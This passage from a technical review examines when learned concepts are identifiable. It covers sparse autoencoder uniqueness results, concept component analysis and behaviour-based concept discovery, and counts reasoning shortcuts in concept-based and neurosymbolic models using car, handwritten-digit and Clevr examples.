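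- Some allowed mixing rule must compensate for $\tau$, so that the representations stay the same. Call the set of such maps $\mathcal T_K$.

Their meta-theorem states that the concepts are identifiable up to a group of transformations $\mathcal G$ if $\mathcal T_Q \cap \mathcal T_K$ lies inside $\mathcal G$. The theorem requires all allowed concept distributions to give zero probability to the same sets. It also requires every mixing rule to be a continuous one-to-one function, possibly followed by a fixed noise step that keeps different distributions different.

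In linear ICA, for example, $\mathcal T_K$ contains every invertible linear map. Requiring the concepts to be independent and non-Gaussian, with variance 1, excludes the maps that mix coordinates but leaves the concepts' order and signs undetermined. The paper concludes that only the order is undetermined, but flipping a concept's sign is also an invertible linear map and preserves all three properties.

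The relevant case for SAEs is sparse dictionary learning, which assumes that at most $s$ concepts are active at once, that a matrix $G$ mixes them, and that any $2s$ columns of $G$ are linearly independent. The last condition makes the mixing one-to-one. If two concept vectors gave the same representation, $G$ would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most $2s$ nonzero entries, so by linear independence it must be zero, and the two vectors are the same.

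If there are three concept directions in a plane and only one concept is active at a time, the representations lie on three lines through the origin, and any other model of this kind must use the same lines. If two of three concepts A, B and C are active at a time, the concept vectors fill the planes AB, AC and BC. $\tau$ must map each plane linearly because the mixing is linear, and the sparsity assumption means the result must be one of these planes. The A axis is where AB and AC meet, so $\tau$ sends it to a line where two of the planes meet, which is also an axis. The same holds for B and C, so $\tau$ can only reorder and rescale the concepts.

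This strong guarantee requires strong assumptions. The concept distribution must give positive probability to every combination of up to $s$ concepts. With 4,096 concepts and 40 active, there are more than $10^{96}$ combinations, and some will never occur because their concepts exclude each other. The argument about intersecting planes suggests that far fewer combinations would be enough.

Ordinary SAE training also doesn't enforce independent decoder columns. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the decoder after training. An exact check is intractable for large matrices, but a sufficient test is easy to compute. If no two columns have an absolute cosine above $\mu$, any set of fewer than $1 + 1/\mu$ columns is independent. However, 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions can't all have pairwise absolute cosines below about 0.033, so this test can't certify more than 15 active features, let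 alone 40. Even a successful check would establish uniqueness only among models that meet the same condition and reproduce the representations exactly.

### Why results on recovery seem to conflict

Three other teams have studied recovery by SAEs directly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that it generally fails. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that the features are essentially unique and that a training algorithm can find them. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the true features aside and prove when two SAEs must agree with each other. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions, with $n$ standing for the number of true features:

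| Result | How features occur | Feature directions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and Ravikumar | At most $s$ active, every combination possible | Any $2s$ linearly independent | Unique up to order and scale |
| Cui and colleagues, general case | Independent, never negative, each inactive with probability $S$ | Opposite pairs or polygons | The true directions minimise the loss, but activations can shrink or vanish |
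| Cui and colleagues, extreme sparsity | The same, with $S$ approaching 1 | No two at an acute angle | Full recovery, and a unique solution if the SAE has exactly $n$ features |
| Chen and colleagues | Never negative, a bounded number active, not too weak when active, any two together in far less than $1/\sqrt n$ of either's occurrences | Cosines close to zero | Directions nearly unique up to order, scale and splitting |
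| Nelson and colleagues | Any two features sometimes occur apart, and activations vary enough | Nearly orthogonal among the features active in any two inputs | Two SAEs match up to order and sign, with a difference that vanishes as reconstruction becomes perfect |

The negative result is easy to see with two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that $r = c_1 - c_2$. An SAE with the true directions computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(r)$ for one feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-r)$ for the other:

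| True activations | Representation | SAE activations |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | (1.0, 0) |
| (1.0, 0.8) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) |

When both features are active, one shrinks and the other vanishes, or both vanish. The SAE still reconstructs $r$ perfectly in every row, so the error doesn't show up in the training loss. Cui and colleagues use the middle row in an example with a third feature, which has its own dimension and an activation of 0.5. The SAE gives that third feature the highest activation, although its true activation is the lowest of the three.

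Any method would have this problem, because the activations (1.0, 0.8) and (0.2, 0) produce the same representation and can't be distinguished using $r$ alone. Extreme sparsity solves the problem because the two features are then almost never active together. For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that mix many features. This may help when other dimensions contain information about the same features, but it can't help here because the representation has lost the information.

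The positive half of their theory covers fewer cases than it seems to. The theorem requires that no two feature directions form an acute angle, and a space with $p$ dimensions can hold at most $2p$ such directions. For 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536, so the theorem doesn't apply to 4,096 features. Their loss also has only a reconstruction term, which isn't enough to guarantee uniqueness. Suppose four features point up, down, left and right in a plane, and the SAE's four directions are rotated 45 degrees from them. With ReLU, the rotated SAE still reconstructs every point perfectly, but each true feature activates two learned ones. A sparsity penalty would rule this out, as would allowing only one active feature.

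Chen and colleagues allow many more directions because they accept small positive cosines between them. They also don't assume the number of features is known, so their guarantee permits splitting. For example, one dictionary may have a single direction for colour words, while another has separate directions for red and blue whose weighted sum points the same way, and both count as correct.

Their limit on co-occurrence is less plausible for language. With 4,096 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 1.6%, so a feature for the Eiffel Tower could appear with a feature for Paris in only a tiny fraction of cases. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the co-occurrence rate approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. Squires and Ravikumar's case places no limit on how often two concepts occur together, as long as the other combinations occur too.

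Even if the answer is unique, training may not find it. Chen and colleagues address this with an algorithm that raises a neuron's firing threshold if it fires too often and lowers it if it hardly ever fires. They prove that a simplified version recovers all the true features. The proof assumes that the feature directions are random Gaussian vectors, holds the threshold fixed, and scales down the SAE's output so that each neuron learns almost independently.

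### Do two training runs find the same features?

Researchers measure the statistical identifiability of SAEs by training two on the same data and comparing them. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Chen and colleagues report that Paulo and Belrose found that TopK features depend heavily on the random seed, and that SAEs trained with the $\|h(r)\|_1$ penalty are more consistent.

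Chen and colleagues found the same ranking on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three seeds and SAEs with about 66,000 neurons. They counted a neuron as recurring if every other run contained one with a similar direction. TopK was the least consistent method, and the penalty method was more consistent than their own algorithm in three of four comparisons. However, their algorithm reconstructed the representations better for the same number of active neurons. These comparisons cover only the neurons with the strongest or most selective activations, either the top 0.3% (about 200 neurons) or 0.05% (about 33), so they don't show how many of the 66,000 recur.

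Even if two SAEs learn identical directions, they could also report different features for the same text. For example, suppose their dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and two features can be active at once. The representation (2, 1) then equals both twice the first direction plus the second, and the first direction plus 1.41 times the third. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that some dictionaries allow a second encoder that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different features on a set of inputs with positive probability.

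Their positive theorem rules this out by requiring the features active in any two inputs, taken together, to be nearly orthogonal. Checking only the combinations that occur makes the condition measurable, unlike the classical version, which covers all possible combinations. To improve agreement in practice, they changed the TopK SAE in three steps. They allowed negative activations, so that one direction can replace a pair of opposite ones. They then added a penalty for overlapping directions, and finally an encoder that refines its answer over several steps. These are the results for pairs of SAEs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active:

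| Version | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Also with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Also with multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. For a typical input, 0.398 means the two TopK SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active features, and 0.631 means about 31. Agreement would look better judged by the cosines alone, which may explain why, according to Nelson and colleagues, earlier work by Song and colleagues judged TopK dictionaries to be stable.

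The version with the most accurate reconstruction was the least stable, which is surprising because the theorem guarantees agreement as the reconstruction error goes to zero. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. On simulated data with random true directions, the same version reached an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for TopK. But on real data, reconstructions still miss about 15% of the representation's squared length, so a guarantee for the limit of zero error barely applies.

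Greater stability also didn't make the features better at detecting known concepts. All four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a benchmark that tests whether a few features can predict a labelled concept.

### Comparing features with labelled concepts

The researchers who derived the log-posterior formula for next-token prediction looked for individual SAE features that match labelled concepts. They trained a linear classifier for each of their 27 word-pair concepts, then searched an SAE's 32,768 features for the one whose activation correlated best with the classifier's output. They compared three existing types of SAE with a "structured" one of their own. It adds a second set of activations that vary together in a small number of patterns, because real concepts often depend on each other. Here are some of the results for Pythia-70M:

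| Concept | Word pairs | TopK | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 158 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Male → female | 52 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| German → Spanish | 228 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Noun → plural | 100 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Pronoun → possessive | 4 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The average correlation across all 27 concepts was below 0.8 for every type of SAE, and for the larger Pythia models too. Even this average may be inflated by chance. The concept with the highest correlation in the table has only four word pairs, and with 32,768 features to choose from, the best random feature could reach a correlation close to 0.97 on eight words. The low scores for countries and capitals are more informative because they come from many more words. They suggest that no single feature tracks this difference well, although a linear classifier can find it.

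### Unmixing log-posteriors

One possible reason for the poor match is that SAEs look for the wrong quantity. If a representation is approximately a linear mixture of log-posteriors, the natural components to extract are the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text. *Concept Component Analysis* proves an approximate formula of this kind for separate concepts, assuming that the context almost settles them, and builds an extraction method on it:

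$$\hat c = \mathcal R(W_e r + b_e), \qquad \hat r = W_d\,\hat c + b_d, \qquad \min\ \mathbb E\big[\|r - \hat r\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal S(g(\hat c))\big].$$

Here $\hat c$ estimates the log-posteriors, $\mathcal R$ is a normalisation step that limits overfitting, and $\mathcal S$ is a sparsity penalty. The encoder has no ReLU. The function $g$ behaves roughly like an exponential for negative inputs, so it turns log-probabilities into something like probabilities before the penalty applies.

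Exponentiating the log-probabilities changes which concepts count as active. A concept value with probability 0.99 has a log-probability of −0.01, while one with probability 0.0001 has a log-probability of −9.2. Under an ordinary SAE penalty on these numbers, the nearly certain value would count as inactive and the nearly impossible one as highly active. Exponentiation turns them back into probabilities, so the more probable value counts as more active.

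The method has no uniqueness theorem of its own. The paper refers to sparse dictionary learning for this step, but its uniqueness theorems require the components of the linear mixture to be sparse. Here the components are log-probabilities, which are far from zero for every absent value, and only their exponentials are sparse. Even that sparsity is doubtful for yes-or-no concepts, because the formula includes a log-posterior for both "yes" and "no", and one of these probabilities is always at least one half. If all concepts are binary and nearly certain, half the entries are active for every text.

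Experiments compared the method with SAEs on the same 27 concepts, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The best version of the method had average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs. Part of this advantage may come from the measure used, because the target is the output of a linear classifier. The new encoder is linear apart from the normalisation, whereas an SAE feature stays at zero whenever its input is below a threshold, so it can't match changes in the classifier's output there.

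Two further tests don't rely on that target. Across 113 classification tasks with between 4 and 128 labelled examples, classifiers trained on the new features were often more accurate than those trained on SAE features, but the difference was not statistically significant. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example because they had been translated or had letters inserted, the new features almost always did better.

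### Starting from the model's behaviour

Both approaches try to extract everything in a representation, leaving someone to work out which features affect a given behaviour. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, start from the behaviour instead. In their example, a language model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants and others with middle incomes, it predicts yes more often for men than for women. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

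Their method needs no concept labels, but it does need inputs sorted by the model's behaviour. It assumes that the log-odds of the behaviour classes are linear in the concepts. It also assumes that, for every concept, some pair of classes differs only in that concept, in the sense that changing it is necessary and sometimes sufficient to turn one behaviour into the other. For example, the two middle-income classes differ only in gender, and the high-income and low-income classes differ only in occupation.

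Training compresses the representation into a few numbers from which a linear classifier must predict the behaviour. This determines the concepts up to an affine map if there are enough classes (at least three for two concepts). The proof uses much the same algebra as for next-token prediction. A second loss requires that, for every pair of classes, some input in one differs from some input in the other along a single coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this leaves only the order and scale of the concepts undetermined.

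The second loss is easy to satisfy if the classes contain many varied examples. When concepts vary continuously, two neighbouring classes will often contain a pair of inputs that differ along a mixed direction, such as one that changes gender a little and occupation a lot. The stated assumptions don't seem to exclude mixed coordinates in that case. Still, in simulations with two or three continuous concepts, the method's learned concepts had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true ones.

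Goyal and colleagues compared their method with SAEs using real biographies and Llama-3.1-8B, but simulated the yes-or-no behaviour so that they knew its causes. They scored how far each learned number depends on only one true concept, with 1 as the maximum. Their method scored 0.86. They tested existing SAEs for all 32 layers, and the two features that best predicted the behaviour scored at most 0.49. When they instead used the true labels to choose the best feature for each concept, the highest SAE score rose to 0.76.

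Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they hadn't been trained to predict this behaviour. They also suspect that SAE features are more fine-grained than the two concepts. For example, an SAE may have features for particular professions but none for income level. Those features could still be correct, but they would represent a different set of concepts.

In a case study without simulated labels, they sorted prompts by how likely Llama was to refuse them and learned two coordinates. Harmful, harmless and only apparently harmful prompts formed separate groups along the two axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. This interpretation is plausible, but the true causes of the refusals are unknown, so the case study doesn't test whether the method recovered them.

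## When does a task allow shortcuts that training accuracy cannot reveal?

The methods so far look for concepts in data or in a finished representation. Other systems learn concepts as an intermediate step in predicting a label, like the car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the concepts have finitely many values, we can count the wrong concept assignments that still predict every training label correctly before we train a model.

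### What the labels determine

For every input $x$, the concept extractor $f$ gives a probability to each combination of concept values, such as "red light, no pedestrian". Such a combination is called a concept vector. The inference layer $\beta$ turns these probabilities into probabilities for the labels. Write $f^*$ and $\beta^*$ for the true extractor and rule behind the training data. Marconato and colleagues show that a model reaches the highest possible likelihood if and only if

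$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta^*(f^*(x))$$

for every input that can occur, apart from a set with probability zero. This equation constrains only the final result. If the rule gives "stop" for two different concept vectors, an extractor can report either one for the same photograph and still satisfy the equation. The likelihood then has several maxima, which is why the correct, swapped and merged extractors all fit the car's data equally well.

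Infinitely many extractors could satisfy the equation, so the theory groups them by what they do to each true concept vector $g$. The concept remapping is the extractor's average output over all inputs with the same true concepts:

$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb E\big[f(x) \mid g\big].$$

For example, if an extractor reports only a red light in 90% of the photographs that show only a pedestrian, the remapping gives "red light only" a probability of 0.9 for that scene. A remapping is deterministic if it always gives the same answer for the same true concepts. There are finitely many deterministic remappings, and the number of deterministic reasoning shortcuts is

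$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf 1\big\{\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\} \;-\; 1.$$

The sum counts the remappings that the extractor can learn and that get every training label right. The final −1 removes the correct remapping. The formula assumes that the input always determines the true concepts and that these concepts always determine the label.

### The count for the car

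The arithmetic for the car is this reference's own application of the formula. Suppose the training data contain all four scenes. "Neither" is the only concept vector that gives "go", so the extractor must report it for a clear road. For each of the other three scenes, it can report any of the three vectors that give "stop". The number of remappings that keep every label right is therefore

$$1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27,$$

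and 26 of them are reasoning shortcuts.

Only six of the 27 remappings give the three stopping scenes three different descriptions. One of these is correct and one swaps the two concepts. In each of the other four, one output matches neither concept. For example, an extractor could report "both" when there is only a red light, and "red light only" when there are both. Its "pedestrian" output would then mean that exactly one of the two is present. The remaining 21 remappings give at least two scenes the same description and so lose information.

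The number of remappings that fit the labels grows quickly as the rule becomes less specific. If $M$ concept vectors give the same label and all of them occur in the data, they multiply the count by $M^M$. If we add a third yes-or-no concept that the rule ignores, such as whether it is raining, six of the eight concept vectors give "stop" and two give "go", so $6^6 \times 2^2 = 186{,}624$ remappings fit. Gaps in the data also add shortcuts. In the original two-concept example, if the training set has no photographs with both a red light and a pedestrian, the extractor can map that scene to any of the four concept vectors, and $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 4 = 36$ remappings fit instead of 27.

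*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies whether a task has any shortcuts at all, which is sometimes all we need to know. According to Marconato and colleagues, it shows that a task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two concept values never turns one fitting remapping into another. The car's task fails this test because we can swap "red light only" and "pedestrian only". Passing the test does not prove that a task has no shortcuts.

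### When the model also learns the rule

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, a paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, extend the count to models that learn the inference layer as well. This requires a new definition of a correct solution, since a learned layer can compensate for reordered concepts. A model has the intended semantics if some reordering $P$ and some one-to-one recoding $\psi$ of each concept satisfy

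$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P^{-1}\psi^{-1}(c)\big).$$

The first equation requires the learned concepts to match the true ones up to "order and a one-to-one recoding of each concept", which is a rung of the ladder. Under the second equation, the inference layer undoes the reordering and recoding, then applies the true rule. A model that maximises the likelihood but fails at least one of these conditions is a joint reasoning shortcut.

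For the car, a learned layer can assign "stop" to any set of concept vectors. The extractor must then report one of the layer's "go" vectors for a clear road and one of its "stop" vectors for each of the other three scenes:

| Vectors that the layer maps to "stop" | Possible layers | Fitting remappings for each layer | Fitting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 × 1³ = 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 × 2³ = 16 | 96 |
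| 3 | 4 | 1 × 3³ = 27 | 108 |

Layers that always stop or never stop cannot fit the data, so the total is 216. The pairs with the intended semantics can list the two concepts in either order and can keep or reverse the meaning of "yes" for each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The other 208 pairs are joint reasoning shortcuts. (This calculation too is this reference's own.)

The proportion of correct solutions is 1 in 27 in both cases, even though there are 208 joint shortcuts and only 26 reasoning shortcuts. Twenty-five of those 26 are also joint shortcuts. The other, the swapped extractor, is a shortcut only when the rule is fixed.

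Bortolotti and colleagues count shortcuts in a larger task, in which a model must decide whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The same extractor reads each digit separately. For digits from 0 to 4, they report 64 reasoning shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. The range appears to be a slip, because a recount gives these numbers for the four digits from 0 to 3. The extractor can map every digit to one of the same parity, in 2⁴ = 16 ways, or every digit to one of the opposite parity, in another 16 ways. If the model may also report the two digits in reverse order, 64 remappings fit the labels, and 63 of them are shortcuts. The same method gives 110,592 joint shortcuts. For the five digits from 0 to 4, the counts are 359 and about 116 million.

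Most of the joint shortcuts differ only in parts of the rule that the model never uses. For example, if an extractor outputs only the digits 0 and 1, the layer can do anything with a 2 or a 3. The 2025 preprint by Bortolotti and colleagues also gives a count that ignores such differences, which reduces the roughly 100,000 joint shortcuts to about 127. The same correction for the car reduces the count from 208 to 100. The unused parts can still matter later, for example if somebody connects the layer to a better extractor.

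### A guarantee when no shortcuts remain

These counts cover only extractors that give one fixed answer for each true concept vector. A real extractor might instead divide its probability between several answers. To cover this case, Bortolotti and colleagues assume that the inference layer satisfies a condition called extremality. Take two concept vectors $c$ and $c'$ for which the layer's most likely labels differ, and any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Extremality requires that

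$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c'\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\ \max_y \beta(c')_y\Big),$$

where $\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c'$ means that the extractor gives $c$ a probability of $\lambda$ and $c'$ the rest. Put simply, hedging between concepts with different labels must make the layer less confident than it could be without hedging.

A layer that uses probabilistic logic satisfies this condition. If the extractor gives "neither" and "red light only" a probability of one half each, the layer gives "stop" a probability of one half. But suppose a layer is certain of "stop" whenever the probability of a red light is above 0.3. An extractor could then report a red light with probability 0.5 whenever there is one, and every label would still be right. The published version requires a strict inequality, whereas the preprint also allowed equality, which would not exclude this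 layer.

The main theorem (3.8 in the preprint, 3.9 in the published version) states that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that satisfies extremality and maximises the likelihood has the intended semantics. It still assumes that inputs reveal the concepts and that concepts determine the label.

The proof relies on every hedging remapping being a weighted mixture of deterministic ones. Suppose a model mixes the correct remapping with another one. Since there are no deterministic shortcuts, the other remapping gives the wrong label for some scene. For that scene, the model divides its probability between concept vectors with different labels, so by extremality it gives the correct label a probability below 1. But the concepts determine the label, so a model with the highest possible likelihood must give the correct label a probability of 1.

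The theorem's condition is hard to meet. Suppose each of the car's four scenes had its own label in the training data. Marconato and colleagues use such a rule as an example of a task without ordinary reasoning shortcuts. But if the model also learns the layer, all 4! = 24 one-to-one remappings of the scenes fit the data with a suitable layer, and only 8 of them have the intended semantics. One of the other 16 is the extractor whose "pedestrian" output means that exactly one of the two concepts is present. More informative labels can't help, because the labels already identify the scene. Label data alone therefore never remove all the joint shortcuts when there are two or more concepts and the extractor is completely flexible.

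Restricting the extractor can remove these shortcuts. Suppose one network detects the red light using only the part of the image that shows the signals, and another detects the pedestrian using only the part that shows the road. Each output can then depend on only one concept. Neither output can be constant, because the model could not then distinguish a clear road from one where only that concept is present. So each network must output either the correct value of its concept or the opposite. This leaves 2 × 2 = 4 solutions under the original "or" rule, all with the intended semantics. The theorem now applies, but only because somebody knew which part of the image to use for each concept.

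Adding two handwritten digits meets the condition in a similar way if the same extractor reads each digit separately. Two 3s add up to 6, and no other pair of equal digits does, so the extractor must give each digit a different label. If the layer after the extractor is learned, the labels can be arbitrary, because that layer can learn to map them to the correct sums. If the rule for addition is fixed, the labels must be correct. This argument fails when the task is to predict only whether the sum is odd or even, because any two equal digits have an even sum.

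### What models learn in practice

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of models on both digit tasks without labels for the individual digits. Only DeepProbLog received the correct rule, and the others had to learn it. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Before scoring the concepts, the researchers matched the learned values to the true ones as well as possible, so using different names for the values did not lower a model's score.

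| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
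| Ensemble of extractors | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

On addition, which has no shortcuts, most models recovered the digits well. On parity, every model scored at least 0.90 on labels but below 0.50 on concepts. Both tasks used the same kind of images and digits, so the difference comes from what the labels reveal about the digits.

The last column measures concept collapse, the extent to which an extractor merges different concept values. It equals $1 - p/m$, where $m$ is the number of possible values and $p$ is the number that the model outputs. A score of 0.80 means that the model output only two of the ten digits. These models apparently learned only to tell even digits from odd ones, which would also explain their concept score of 0.07. If a model uses one name for all five even digits and another for all five odd digits, each name is right for one digit in five. Matching the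 names to two of the digits gives an F1 score of 1/3 for each of those two and 0 for the other eight, an average of 0.067.

Bortolotti and colleagues see this as a sign of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simpler functions than the intended ones. For the models that used only two names, counting the possible namings supports this interpretation. An extractor can name the ten digits in about 834 million ways without giving an even and an odd digit the same name, and only 90 of those ways use just two names. If training chose among them at random, it would almost never produce a model that uses only two.

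The evidence is weaker for DeepProbLog, which Bortolotti and colleagues also cite as an example of high collapse. With the rule fixed, a remapping chosen at random from those that fit the training data would use 6.7 of the ten digits on average, a collapse of 0.33. DeepProbLog's collapse was close to this average, at 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it may have found an arbitrary shortcut rather than an especially simple one.

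Low collapse doesn't mean the concepts are right either. The self-explaining network used nearly all ten digits in the parity task, yet its concept score was only 0.49. Marconato and colleagues point out that the collapse metric cannot detect a model that swaps two concepts without merging them. In the car example, it would miss five of the 26 reasoning shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the learned rules on the true digits, renamed to match the model's own names. In the parity task, the rules scored between 0.36 and 0.54, no better than guessing. We would expect this after a collapse. A complete rule for a pair of digits has 100 entries, but a model that outputs only two distinct digits uses just four of them, so training does not constrain the other 96.

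Even the results for addition depend on details of training. The concept bottleneck model's objective included a small extra term that encouraged it to use many concept values. Without this term, the label score was still 0.98, but the concept score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and the score for the learned rule fell from 1.00 to 0.37. So a model can score very well on labels and still learn poor concepts, even in a task without shortcuts. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only models that fit the data perfectly.

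### Beyond handwritten digits

Clevr consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. In the version that Bortolotti and colleagues used, each scene contains two to four objects and belongs to one of three classes. For example, the first class requires a large cube and a large cylinder. All three models they tested had a label score of 0.99, but their concept scores were between 0.19 and 0.25, and their collapse was between 0.35 and 0.57. The two models that learned the rule scored only 0.01 when they received the true concepts.

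The class definitions help explain this result. An object can have any of eight colours, but only blue and yellow appear in the rules, and only in the rule for the third class. So even a model that has the correct rules can confuse red with green in every scene and still predict every label correctly. Clevr resembles the car's task with the added concept of rain.

The results for BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts, are harder to interpret. DeepProbLog scored 0.44 on concepts and 0.69 on labels, while the concept bottleneck model scored 0.43 and 0.62. Since neither model came close to predicting the labels perfectly, shortcuts may not be the main reason for the low concept scores.

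*Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) uses playing cards for a simpler test of a system that combines a neural network with logical rules. In one task, the label is the card's rank multiplied by a number for its suit. The 3 of clubs (3 × 2) and the 2 of spades (2 × 3) therefore have the same label, 6. Over five training runs, accuracy on the labels converged to the same level, but accuracy on the individual cards varied widely. Each run assigned the cards differently and merged a different number of them. In a second task, every card had a unique label, and no such shortcuts occurred. Comparing several runs can therefore reveal that a task has shortcuts, although runs that agree could all have learned the same one.

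### The limits of the theory

The counts and the theorem describe models that fit an unlimited amount of data perfectly. For models that only come close, Marconato and colleagues review a result by Wang and colleagues (2023) about tasks in which the same extractor processes $k$ separate inputs. The result requires that $k$ copies of one concept value never give the same label as $k$ copies of another, which is true for addition but not for parity. If this condition holds and the label error is small, the concept error is at most proportional to the $k$-th root of the label error.

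The root makes this guarantee rather weak. Suppose an extractor misreads one 3 in ten as a 5. If the two images in a pair are independent, it will misread both digits in one in a hundred pairs of 3s. The condition guarantees a wrong label only for those pairs. For two inputs, the bound therefore allows a concept error of around 10% with a label error of 1%, and it gets weaker as $k$ grows. Addition exposes more of these errors than the bound requires, because misreading just one of the two 3s also gives a wrong sum (8 instead of 6), so about 19% of pairs of 3s would get a wrong label. The number of training examples needed to guarantee a concept error below $\epsilon$ grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon^k$. Nobody has extended this bound to extractors that process the whole input at once.

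The assumption that the input reveals the true concepts fails when a van hides a pedestrian, and the assumption that the concepts determine the label fails when drivers sometimes stop for no visible reason. Bortolotti and colleagues consider these assumptions technically challenging to relax, and they cite earlier work showing that shortcuts may be impossible to avoid if the concepts don't determine the label.

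The theory also needs a list of discrete concepts and a layer that outputs them. A foundation model has neither, so we cannot list the possible remappings and count those that fit, as we could for the car. Bortolotti and colleagues plan to extend their theory to general neural networks and large language models.

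## If the concepts are identified, are shortcuts ruled out?

An identifiability guarantee limits how far the learned concepts can differ from the true ones, so it rules out some of the remappings that count as shortcuts. How many remain depends on the ambiguity the guarantee leaves.

### From ambiguity to surviving shortcuts

In the earlier example, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the training data includes all four scenes. Without a guarantee, the task has 26 reasoning shortcuts if the "or" rule is fixed and 208 joint reasoning shortcuts if the model learns the rule. The table shows how many remain under each kind of guarantee. We calculated these counts for this report.

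| What the guarantee leaves open | Reasoning shortcuts (fixed rule) | Joint shortcuts (learned rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (no guarantee) | 26 | 208 |
| Any one-to-one recoding of the four combinations | 5 | 16 |
| The order of the concepts and which value means "yes" | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing (exact recovery) | 0 | 0 |

A one-to-one recoding gives each scene its own description, though possibly the wrong one. Under the fixed rule, a clear road must keep its description, because only "neither" gives "go". The other three scenes can receive the remaining descriptions in 3! = 6 ways, five of which are wrong. A learned layer can instead assign "stop" to whichever descriptions the three stopping scenes receive, so all 24 recodings fit. Eight of them have the intended semantics, and the other 16 are joint shortcuts.

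If only the order of the concepts and the meaning of "yes" are undetermined, those eight recodings are the only candidates. The fixed rule excludes every recoding that reverses a concept. For example, an extractor that reversed the red light would report one on a clear road, and the car would stop. The only remaining shortcut swaps the names of the two concepts. With a learned layer, no shortcuts remain, because the training data contain all four scenes and the layer has to undo whatever the extractor did.

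The weakest guarantee in the table removes every shortcut that merges scenes, which accounts for 21 of the 26 reasoning shortcuts and 192 of the 208 joint ones. The 16 remaining joint shortcuts predict the right action in every scene, so they do harm only when somebody reads the concepts or reuses the extractor for another task.

Some guarantees separate certain concepts and leave others mixed, as the class-label theorems do when one concept fails their diversity condition. Whether the mixing matters depends on the task. For example, we can add a third concept, rain, that plays no part in the traffic rule. Suppose a guarantee recovers the pedestrian exactly but allows any one-to-one recoding of the pair "red light, rain". Four recodings fit the labels under the fixed rule, and all four get the red light right, so only rain can be wrong. If the guarantee instead recovers rain exactly and leaves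 the red light mixed with the pedestrian, six recodings fit, and five of them get the red light or the pedestrian wrong.

Theorems about continuous variables often leave an invertible linear map undetermined, which is similar but not identical to recoding the four scenes. A linear map with a shift that turns two yes-or-no values into two yes-or-no values can only reorder or reverse them, so it allows eight recodings instead of 24. With continuous values, infinitely many linear maps are possible. Suppose a car brakes when $r + p$ passes a threshold, where $r$ measures how clearly a red light is visible and $p$ how close a pedestrian is. If an extractor outputs $r' = r + \tfrac12 p$ and $p' = \tfrac12 p$, their sum is still $r + p$, so the car always brakes at the right moment even though $p'$ understates how close pedestrians are.

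A learned linear layer could undo any such map and predict correctly even in new scenes, if the training scenes vary in every direction. But each learned number could still mix the two concepts, in which case the model would not have the intended semantics.

### Correct concepts with a wrong rule

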